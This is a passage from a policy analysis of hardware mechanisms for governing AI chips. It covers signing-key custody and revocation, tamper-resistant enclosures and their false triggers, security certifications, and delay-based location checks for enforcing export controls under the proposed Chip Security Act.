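*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, argues that whoever holds the key that signs the licenses is in effect the governing authority. It suggests giving the key to an escrow agent, a regulator, or a group of stakeholders, a minimum number of whom must sign. Suppose five parties each hold a share, three must sign, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing control of its share. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing three shares in the same year is about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single holder. But an emergency repair would have to wait for three signatures, and under a treaty the signers might be rivals.

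Some keys are also hard to replace because makers burn them, or fingerprints of them, permanently into the hardware so that an owner cannot substitute others. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani found devices still relying on start-up keys leaked in earlier years, because the hardware offers no easy way to change them. A chip that stores its license issuer's public key in unchangeable memory would have the same weakness. If the matching secret key leaked, anyone who had it could issue valid licenses for the chip. Makers could install several issuer keys at the factory and provide a way to retire one permanently, much as the spare libraries on Estonian cards allowed a switch.

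Retiring a key is harder if chips work offline. *Resourced Authority* recommends that chips never depend on contacting the governing body while they run, which prevents an outage from stopping honest users. But an offline chip can't receive notice that its issuer's key has leaked unless its owner passes the notice on, and an owner with forged licenses has no reason to do so.

Using many keys limits the damage from each leak but gives the maker more keys to guard. Among the images Binarly scanned, Lenovo used 154 different Platform Keys and Acer six. A separate key for each batch of 10,000 AI chips would confine a leak to 1% of a million-chip fleet if the issuer stored the keys apart. A 2023 break-in at MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, exposed four start-up keys and 27 firmware-signing keys together.

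### Updates

To catch an error like the one in NVIDIA's driver, somebody has to run the forbidden task on each new version before signing it. The two news sites found the driver's error by running essentially the same test. The driver lifted the mining limit only in some configurations, so testing one configuration would not be enough. Requiring more signatures would not have kept the faulty driver from being released, since several parties can approve a faulty release as easily as one.

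Monitoring a gradual rollout would not catch this kind of error either. Google halts an update when attestation failures rise, but a release that removes a limit causes no failures.

Expiry dates can limit how long a faulty release is useful. Smith points out that NVIDIA's driver had no expiry date. A date helps only if the hardware enforces it. In 2025 Matrosov and Pagani examined 21,610 firmware images that contained a certificate for one of Intel's integrity checks, and more than 67% of the certificates had expired.

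Compulsory updates would fix devices whose owners would rather keep the fault, but they would also spread the maker's next mistake to every device. The scheme's operator would therefore want to be able to withdraw a release quickly, and the chips would need to reject the withdrawn version afterwards, as the later RTX 3060 cards did.

Regulators also need to hear about flaws early. Infineon knew about its weak keys eight months before the public did, and AMD knew about its faulty signature check more than four months before. During those months, a regulator that hadn't been told would have kept accepting signed reports that the chip's maker already had reason to doubt.

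## How well do built-in protections hold when the owner tampers with the chip?

Current protections would probably stop most companies from tampering with their AI chips, but not a determined state. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose sealing AI chips in tamper-resistant enclosures, but judge that states can likely break into the best enclosures now on sale. Those enclosures protect small devices that store secret keys, and no AI accelerator appears to ship in one. Nobody has published what it would cost to remove the limits on each chip, which largely determines whether an owner could do it to thousands.

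### An owner with a reason to tamper

A governance feature may have to work against the chip's own owner, who can tamper with it in private for years. CNAS (2024) gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorized apps. Users have found ways around the restriction on many versions, and Apple has responded with updates. This works for Apple partly because most owners want the updates. A buyer who needs 100,000 unrestricted accelerators would have far more money and motivation than a phone owner, and no reason to install an update that restored the restriction.

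Ansari divides attackers into three tiers and suggests a different standard of protection for each.

| Attacker | What the attacker could realistically do | What protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial companies avoiding license costs or reporting rules | Mostly exploit weak firmware or flawed license checks, or disguise their workloads | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| Well-funded groups outside government, in countries with lax enforcement | Physically attack selected chips | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
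| States with specialized chip laboratories | Alter or take apart individual chips, or compromise the supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari thinks current techniques, such as signed firmware and secure boot, can in principle handle the commercial tier. But the boundaries between tiers are less firm than they appear in the table. The Shenzhen workshops that repair banned accelerators are commercial businesses that already work on the boards every day. If one of them learned to remove a limit, it could sell the service to companies that lack the skills.

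Petrie and Aarne also distinguish covert attackers, who tamper only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who don't mind being caught. A company breaking domestic rules would be covert. Any employee might report it, so it would probably involve only a few trusted people and a small number of chips, which it could claim to have lost. But covert schemes can include more people. Dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved in changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

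A state that secretly violated a treaty could use hundreds of specialists to defeat the chips' protections. It might also help design the governance hardware and leave a subtle weakness in it to exploit later. If a state openly abandoned the treaty, it could assign thousands of experts to the work.

Visible traces of tampering can deter only attackers who want to avoid detection. To stop someone who tampers openly, the chip would have to disable itself before they could remove the limit.

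### What security certificates cover

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for products that store and use secret keys, has four levels of physical security:

| Level | Physical protection required, in outline |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial-grade components |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or similar features that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of secret keys if someone opens a cover or door |
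| 4 | Detection of attempts to break in from any direction, with erasure of keys, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Level 4, the top rating, is closest to what a governance enclosure would need. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with this rating in 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. The companies publish little about the devices' defenses. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, but researchers did break an older IBM model. With so few products and so little public information, the lack of known failures is weak evidence that the devices would withstand an attack by a state.

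A certificate for such a device also wouldn't transfer to an accelerator. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list three differences: GPUs give off much more heat, they may have more numerous or more delicate connections, and their high temperatures may disrupt the sensors that detect tampering. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also names cooling and fast connections as obstacles, because both have to cross the wall of the enclosure. It adds that there is little evidence of how well tamper-proofing works in practice.

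Common Criteria is an international certification scheme in which evaluators test a product against a document called a security target, which sets out the threats the product should resist and the conditions it will operate in. If the document assumes that only trusted staff can reach the machine, the certificate is not evidence that the product resists a hostile owner. The scheme's best-known rating, from 1 to 7, measures how thoroughly the evaluators checked the product. A separate rating covers how capable an attacker the product should withstand.

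Neither scheme estimates what it would cost to defeat 10,000 copies of a product. Certification can also miss a maker's mistake, as it did with Infineon's weak keys. A certificate for the part that stores the keys does not show that a usage meter elsewhere on the chip counts correctly.

### What chipmakers promise

Confidential computing protects a customer's data from other customers and from the data center operator. NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing in the H100 separates the threats the feature is meant to stop from those outside its scope. Ansari reports that sophisticated physical attacks are generally out of scope for confidential computing. He also cites RAND's finding that the H100's security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack, because NVIDIA designed them for shared clouds.

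NVIDIA's release notes for the H100 feature list a known issue in which a sophisticated attacker with physical access or administrator rights might capture encrypted data and try to break the encryption. As a workaround, NVIDIA advises users to restart their protected virtual machines from time to time, which creates new keys. This is reasonable advice for a customer protecting its own data, but in governance the user might be the attacker, and would not restart the machines.

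Researchers with physical access have defeated some of the protections that Intel and AMD build into server processors. Both companies responded that their products are not designed to prevent such attacks, which is consistent with their published threat models. A regulator therefore could not rely on these features if it suspected the owner.

*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the Flashbots forum about trusted execution environments (TEEs), is more optimistic. It attributes the failures to a lack of demand for stronger protection and argues that the technology to provide it has existed for a long time. It notes that Intel once included stronger memory protection and then removed it because it slowed the processor. Flashbots builds on these processors and so has an interest in the technology's success, but the example does suggest that some weaknesses are commercial choices.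 If so, a government that required stronger protection might get it, with some loss of speed.

### Seals, cameras and inspections

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it but doesn't stop them. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that nuclear inspectors use. Data centers usually have cameras already. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to accelerators would take two to ten person-years, and that a design could be ready for use within one to three years.

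Seals have a poor record when experts test them. Petrie and Aarne cite a study by Roger Johnston and two colleagues, whose team at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported defeating every kind of seal it studied, often quickly and with simple tools. They also note that some seals used in arms control have reportedly been compromised. The Los Alamos tests may overstate the risk in a data center, because the testers could practice and did not have to defeat thousands of seals unnoticed. But they show that when a skilled attacker has had time alone with a chip, an intact seal is weak evidence that the chip is untouched.

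Seals are therefore most useful when combined with random inspections. Inspectors would need to sample as many chips as they would if they took chips apart, but they wouldn't have to destroy any. If an owner has tampered with 1,000 of 100,000 sealed chips and inspectors recognize only half of the broken seals, they would need to examine 598 chips for a 95% chance of finding a broken seal. At ten minutes per chip, that is about 100 hours of work. If the owner had tampered with only ten chips, inspectors would need to examine about 26,000 for the same chance, even if they recognized every broken seal.

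Inspectors would also find seals that technicians had damaged by accident. If that happened to one seal in 200, a sample of 299 from an honest owner would include at least one damaged seal 78% of the time. Inspectors would have to compare each damaged seal with maintenance records and camera footage, so the records would need protection too. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could use repairs to disguise tampering.

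The nuclear comparison has limits. Ansari points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, while a smuggled chip gives off no such signal. Nuclear inspections also took decades to develop and still have gaps.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the device's secret keys when its sensors detect tampering. Stricter versions also permanently disable the accelerator, for example by setting tiny one-time switches throughout the chip. Typically, a fine mesh of conductors runs through the enclosure's walls, and sensors detect changes in its electrical properties. Other sensors can detect radiation or unusual temperatures and voltages. A battery keeps the sensors running while the machine is unplugged.

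Another design derives the secret key from the physical structure of the enclosure, so opening the enclosure destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, while active sensors can respond within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two approaches.

Cooling an enclosed chip is a major engineering problem, because a current NVIDIA chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a chip producing 700 watts behind two centimeters of solid copper would be about 42°C hotter than the copper's outer surface. They think the problem is solvable, perhaps with a sealed liquid loop inside the enclosure, but no design has solved it.

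Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an acceptable cost increase would be 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the hardware and 20% if leaders strongly support it. For a $30,000 accelerator, those increases are $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. These are targets, not estimates of what an enclosure would cost.

#### False triggers

If an enclosure disables the chip when it detects tampering, a false trigger destroys an honest owner's hardware. Petrie and colleagues say the false-trigger rate will depend on how engineers calibrate the sensors, but they give no figure. If one enclosure in 1,000 triggered falsely each year, a fleet of one million would lose 1,000 accelerators a year, worth $30 million. At the replacement rate of Delta's A100s, the same fleet would already need roughly 3,600 replacements a year, so false triggers would add about a quarter.

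More sensors make an enclosure harder to defeat but raise the number of false triggers. Petrie and Aarne recommend many sensors that can each trigger the response, so that disabling one isn't enough to get in. If an enclosure had 20 sensors and each triggered falsely once in 10,000 years, a million enclosures would have 2,000 false triggers a year. Requiring two sensors to agree would remove most of these, but a break-in that only one sensor detected would then succeed.

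Faults with a shared cause could do more damage than scattered ones. If the cooling failed in a hall of 10,000 accelerators and the heat triggered the tamper response in every enclosure, the owner would lose $300 million of hardware. A saboteur might also try to trigger the response on purpose, and Petrie and colleagues list resistance to this among their design requirements. Their design also triggers the response if both outside power and the battery fail, so an accelerator left in storage for too long could disable itself.

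Erasing only the keys would make these errors less damaging, because the maker could inspect the accelerator and install new keys. This would require a secure repair process and leave the owner without the chip during the repair. Erasing only the keys would also provide less protection, because an owner who wanted only the computing power might not need them.

#### One chip or a whole rack?

A single enclosure for many accelerators would be faster to design, because it would not have to fit tightly around each chip. But accelerators break, and a sealed enclosure is hard to repair. At the rates implied by Delta's six replacements, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have very roughly a 23% to 45% chance of needing at least one replacement a year.

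Operators could put spare accelerators in a rack-sized enclosure and leave the broken ones inside, but one successful break-in would still give an attacker 72 GPUs. With one accelerator per enclosure, technicians could swap faulty units as they do now, and an attacker would have to break into each one separately.

### Revoking compromised keys

If an attacker extracts the key from a chip, the maker can revoke the key by adding it to a list that checkers no longer accept. The chip then fails attestation and, if the license issuer also uses the list, cannot get a new license. Revocation needs no special enclosure, but it works only after somebody discovers the extraction. One warning sign would be reports from two places at once under the same chip identity. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that accelerators regularly send a signal that all is well, and that inspectors investigate those that stop,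 but inspectors would then again have to tell broken chips from tampered ones.

Revocation does little damage if each chip has its own key, because the loss of one key affects only one chip. It is much less useful if all chips depend on a shared secret. For example, a maker could encrypt the firmware the accelerator needs, so that opening a chip's enclosure makes the chip useless. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker who obtained the firmware once could use every opened chip, and that a single employee could leak it.

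If a weakness exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips, the maker would have to either revoke all those keys or accept statements that might be forged. Revoking them all would be practical only if owners could renew their keys, as Estonian cardholders could. Ansari adds that if a cryptographic method built into the circuits becomes unsafe, the only remedy is to replace the hardware. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that quantum computers cannot break.

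### Could research produce protection against states?

Supporters of stronger enclosures have become less confident in existing products. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues wanted their hardware to resist even states, but were unsure whether states could break the best enclosures. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that states likely could. They still favor more research, and propose spending $10 million to $100 million to develop the whole system, including a guarantee processor and software to check rules. They would start with tamper evidence and leave resistance to openly hostile states for a separate project, perhaps run by governments with access to classified work. O'Gara and colleagues also call for research on resisting well-funded attackers, potentially including states.

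Others urge more caution about relying on the technology. Lennart Heim, who studies how governments could regulate AI through computing power, co-wrote a 2024 paper that, according to Ansari, calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". In a separate paper, Heim and two colleagues warn that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties. Ansari wants governments to fund research on these mechanisms but not to pass laws that assume they already exist. He noted that, as of April 2026, nobody had built the flexHEG design or the distributed off-switches, or tested them against physical attacks.

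The two sides disagree more about how much policy should depend on the technology than about the technology itself. Both accept that protection need not be perfect. Petrie and Aarne argue that protections only have to make cheating not worthwhile, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that deterred violations without perfect verification. The convention is a poor example because it has no standing inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after joining.

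Self-disabling chips might be useful even if a state could defeat them, because removing their limits could still be expensive. If each attempt costs $5,000 and a failed attempt destroys a $30,000 accelerator, each failure costs the owner $35,000.

| Attempts that succeed | Cost per freed chip if failure destroys it | Cost per freed chip if failure does no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $8,900 | $5,600 |
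| 50% | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 10% | $320,000 | $50,000 |

At a 50% success rate, disabling a chip's protections would cost more than buying a chip, though a state that could not legally buy chips might still pay. With practice, the state would probably succeed more often and spend less per attempt, so a design that looked safe in its first year might not be safe in its third.

Ansari and the flexHEG researchers Petrie and Aarne disagree about whether physical attacks could be extended to a whole fleet. Ansari thinks altering thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible, even for a state, and worries more about changes made at the factory. Petrie and Aarne think a state might set up a systematic process once it found a weakness. If each chip took one technician one day, 1,000 technicians could process 100,000 chips in 100 working days, which a large state could afford. If each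 chip took a month in a specialized laboratory, the same staff would need about eight years, and most of the chips would be obsolete before they finished.

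## Can location checks be relied on to enforce export controls?

Location checks would probably expose large diversions of AI chips sooner than today's controls, but they could not prevent smuggling on their own. A check can show that a chip is close enough to a known location that it can't be in China, but not who is using it. Under the bill now before Congress, a diverted chip would also keep working. As of early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include that bill in the annual defense bill but had not published the final text.

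### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version 42–0 on March 26, 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic with no legal background, quotes the main provisions of the committee's text.

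The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The main options are inspections of the buyer's facility, statements by companies that their chips are accounted for, and location signals from the chips. An earlier version of the bill, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted company statements only from businesses with US headquarters that keep continuous, secure control of the chips.

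Who picks the option matters because a company would be tempted to pick the cheapest. Rehman reads the bill as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department, but the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill, says companies would decide.

The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. These provisions set no maximum rate of missed diversions or false alarms, so Commerce could accept a weak check if it judged that nothing better was practicable in time.

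The committee also gave Commerce more time than the original bill did:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Require basic mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Require reports when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip was not diverted | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
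| Require the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the law took effect at the end of 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027, and stronger ones might not be mandatory until the end of 2030. Designing and validating a new chip takes two to three years, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The first mechanisms would therefore have to be inspections, paperwork, or software and firmware on existing chips.

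The committee's text may not be the one that becomes law. Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered another version for the House defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the measures needed, and that leaders expected to release the package within days. The package would also include a bill barring sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and another restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

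### Supporters and opponents

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of NVIDIA, a member of the association, told him in technical discussions that the company could do what the bill requires. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review, they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

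Foster's account comes from one side of the debate, but it is plausible because NVIDIA already sells much of the technology. It also doesn't entirely contradict the trade group, because a company may be able to build a feature that nobody has yet tested across hundreds of thousands of chips in other companies' buildings.

NVIDIA's public position on chip smuggling has changed. In August 2025 the company said that building big data centers from smuggled chips was neither technically nor economically feasible, according to Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025). By December 2026 Huang had acknowledged the smuggling to the Senate, and NVIDIA had announced that foreign neoclouds must use Fleet Intelligence. The company told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the tool would help combat "possible smuggling and diversion",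 but gave no start date.

Location tracking has support from Republicans, Democrats and part of the AI industry. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at a hearing that every exported chip should be tagged to show which country it goes to. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026) describes a letter in which companies backing the bill rejected the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad. Supporters argue that tracking would let sellers ship to Malaysia or Indonesia with less fear that the chips would end up in China.

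The White House opposed the three bills in August, Semafor reported. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add the bills to the defense package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

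CSIS worries that buyers will see chips with built-in tracking as instruments of American policy and turn to other suppliers. It points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying F-35 fighter jets partly because of American control over the software. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, replies that the Act's text rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. That legal limit may not reassure buyers, since China accused NVIDIA of hiding such features before any such law existed.

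### How a delay-based check works

The bill's location signals would probably come from delay-based checks, which the bill's supporters also call ping-based location verification. These checks first require a record of where each chip is supposed to be and a set of landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places.

A landmark server near the approved location then times the chip's signed reply to a random challenge. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the chip can be at most 150 kilometers away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. The server repeats the exchange several times and keeps the shortest time, which includes the least delay from congestion. The chip passes if no forbidden territory lies within the resulting maximum distance of the server.

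Suppose the approved location is Kuala Lumpur and there is a landmark server in the city. If a chip answers the server within 12 milliseconds, it is within 1,800 kilometers. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is slightly farther away, so the chip cannot be in China. A chip in Kuala Lumpur would normally reply much faster than 12 milliseconds, so it could pass the check even over an indirect connection.

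The margin is much smaller near the border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within about 0.9 milliseconds to show that it is not in China. That time includes producing the signature, and each millisecond the chip spends on this adds 150 kilometers to the circle's radius. CSIS mentions a firmware update to make the checks fast enough, estimated to cost under $1 million.

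The best published figure for accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometers), which Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Light covers that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so this accuracy requires a nearby server and a very direct connection. It is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to distinguish two data centers in the same city. The Heritage Foundation cites a demonstration on H100s, which suggests that the method can run on existing chips. Nobody appears to have published how often it fails for honest owners across a large fleet.

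Satellite positioning would be more precise than timing a chip's responses, but less trustworthy. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. A response delay is harder to fake because network problems can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

CSIS reports critics' concern that a state controlling its own networks could falsify the results of location checks. This concern applies more to methods that infer location from network addresses than to delay-based checks, because slowing traffic cannot make a chip appear closer to a landmark server. But the signature used in a delay-based check proves that the right chip answered only if the chip's key is still secret. These checks are therefore no more secure than the chip's root of trust, and a state with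 a specialized laboratory is the attacker most likely to defeat them.

### Why an honest chip can fail

A delay-based check either shows that a chip is close enough to rule out diversion or leaves the regulator unsure. Most of the reasons for an inconclusive result are unrelated to smuggling.

Many data centers sit behind firewalls or lack a reliable internet link, and operators deliberately cut some off from outside networks, all of which can keep chips from responding to a location check. CSIS adds that the largest cloud companies rarely run all the chips they have bought at once, so a missing signal is not good evidence of diversion. Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't respond either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that has promoted the method, lists this as the method's main blind spot. Broken chips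 and failed updates also cause missing signals.

The records can be wrong as well. If a company in Singapore lawfully sells 500 accelerators to one in Japan and nobody updates the records, all 500 will fail the check. CSET recommends making a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even when the chip changes hands. The House committee's text lets Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it to, which Rehman considers a mistake. Without such a record, the people running the check would depend on what each seller and reseller told them.

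The committee's text partly deals with these failures. It requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip was not diverted, so a chip that simply doesn't respond would trigger one. But Commerce must first allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, which would prevent reports for most short outages. Operators whose machines are offline could use audits instead, as the CAIS Action Fund points out.

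A smuggler could exploit that exception by claiming to run an offline data center. The smuggler who fooled inspectors in Malaysia with 2,400 installed chips would have passed a single audit. Rehman notes that the text specifies "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, and that owners who know the date can prepare. Random visits at short notice would be much harder to pass.

### CSET's comparison

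The most thorough public assessment of the options is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen. They judged each method by whether its result can be verified, how accurate it is, how well it resists cheating, and whether it can be repeated. Only two methods met all four criteria.

| Method | CSET's verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based checks | Meets all four criteria | No answer from chips that are off or offline |
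| Physical inspections | Meets all four criteria | Expensive to repeat across many sites |
| Video inspections | Not secure enough | The owner can stage them |
| Mail-in inspections | Not secure enough | Depends on the owner's cooperation |
| Inventory software | Not secure enough | Depends on the owner's records |
| GPS | Not secure enough | Weak indoors and easy to fake |
| Location inferred from network connections | Not secure enough | Indirect evidence |

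By this standard, the bill's list is too generous. A company's statement that its chips are accounted for depends on the company's honesty and records. Relying on such a statement is reasonable for a large American cloud provider that never gives up possession of its chips, but much less so for a reseller.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that physical inspections did not outperform delay-based checks on this measure in any scenario. The result therefore does not depend on one favorable scenario, but all the scenarios came from the same model. If that model overstated how many smuggled chips the checks would flag, it would have done so in every scenario.

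Estimates of the cost of location checks differ by more than tenfold. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) put a software-only version at less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSIS estimates $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers alone, or $25,000 per server per year. Across a million chips, that is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year, a tiny fraction of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. Companies would also have to pay for compliance staff, audits and investigations of failed checks, which could easily cost more than the servers. CSET calls the total cost feasible but "non-trivial".

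CSET recommends that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, and impose a specific one only after a trial period. It also wants a certified third party to run the servers, so that no company checks its own customers. NVIDIA, however, runs Fleet Intelligence itself and earns money from the companies it would report. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses communication delays and data from the server to judge whether a chip is where it should be. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

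CSET concludes that location checks would improve enforcement by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive, but warns that the checks' shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. In 2025 Feldgoise told Marketplace that tracking could be an effective deterrent. In 2026 he said that the checks could deter some smuggling, but that no one can know exactly how much.

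### How much do current controls miss?

BIS now looks for diverted chips by combining trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks, in which officials visit foreign buyers to see whether the goods are there. These methods find some smugglers. Prosecutors and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes involving AI chips, but nobody knows how many others exist.

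Tavenner cites an unattributed estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, have built statistical models that start from the known smuggling schemes and estimate the rest. The results depend heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to go undetected. If it is half, the true total is twice the known one, and if it is 90%, ten times.

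Other evidence supports an estimate of this size. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of controlled NVIDIA chips into China in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, or 270,000 over two years at the same pace. Black-market prices are probably higher, which would mean fewer chips, but the $1 billion figure is a minimum.

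The March 2026 indictment over servers sold through a company in Southeast Asia also indicates the scale. If all $2.5 billion worth had reached China, and the money had paid only for chips at $30,000 each, the case would account for about 83,000 chips. The real number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts, but a single buyer could still have been responsible for a substantial share of the total.

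In simulations published by CNAS (2023), organized smugglers might obtain anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips, depending on the assumptions. The recent estimates of smuggling are at the top of that range.

Buyers have deceived chip makers as well as sellers. CSIS reports that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. FDD Action reports that TSMC came under investigation after some of its advanced chips turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator. If the two million figure is right, it is more than four times the smuggling estimate, though a bare chip is not a finished accelerator.

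There appears to be no published failure rate for end-use checks on AI chips. Officials can't visit every buyer and would presumably concentrate on suspicious ones, so such a rate would overstate how common failures are among all buyers. Passing a check also proves little, since the Malaysian smuggler passed one and the defendants in the 2026 case allegedly filled warehouses with replicas to do the same. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes verifying end use inside China as structurally very difficult, because buyers there can redirect chips after import and hide behind shell companies.

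### Would an imperfect check be better?

Location checks can probably be relied on to enforce export controls against accelerator smuggling. A delay-based check would expose the most damaging kind of diversion that paper controls miss, in which one buyer moves thousands of chips at once. Replica servers couldn't sign a response, and the real ones would answer from China too late or not at all. If 0.5% of chips break, an honest owner of 2,400 would have about 12 that don't respond, so an owner whose 2,400 chips all failed to respond could not plausibly blame breakdowns.

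Stopping diversion quickly matters as much as detecting it. Suppose a buyer orders $2.5 billion worth of servers in equal monthly shipments over a year and diverts all of them. If officials halted sales after two months because the chips weren't responding to location checks, the buyer would have diverted about $420 million worth instead of the full amount. Smugglers would respond by using more shell companies and smaller orders, but that would take time and money, which is part of the benefit CSET expects.

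Alarms would also be more reliable than in the earlier example, where smuggling was rare. Suppose five million chips are exported, 450,000 are diverted, and 25,000 of the others are silent because they are broken. If all the diverted chips went silent, they would make up about 95% of the silent chips. That share would drop to 62% if another 250,000 undiverted chips were switched off or offline. It would drop further, to 14%, if the checks worked so well that only 45,000 chips were diverted. Regulators would then need inspections or better records to keep the system useful, because most silent chips would be false leads.

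A false alarm would usually lead to an explanation from the owner or a visit rather than a disabled chip, because the bill rules out kill switches. This makes the errors tolerable, but it also weakens the penalty. A smuggled accelerator keeps running in China, and the buyer on record may be a shell company that no longer exists. The check can help officials block the next sale, but only if somebody follows up. CSIS argues that BIS lacks the staff and tools to do so, and that more investigators would achieve more than features on chips. A 2025 CNAS report on chip smuggling proposed a cheaper addition, which is to require companies to notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. A location check needs that information to establish where a chip belongs.

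Foster wants to go further with a bill he plans for 2027, which would require a license to operate advanced GPUs. A system would verify the license before a chip could connect. This could stop a smuggled chip instead of just reporting it, but an honest owner would lose computing time with each false alarm.

Even if every location check worked perfectly, the checks would miss several kinds of evasion. The chips Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC were not an American company's product, so no American seller could have checked them. The checks would not cover chips already smuggled unless someone exported or transferred them again. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, because a GPU in Singapore can serve customers anywhere.

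Remote access is the largest of these gaps. At the December hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass every location check. The Commerce Department issued a rule against such access in November (Dille 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*), and enforcing it depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

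## Which governance uses can tolerate these error rates?

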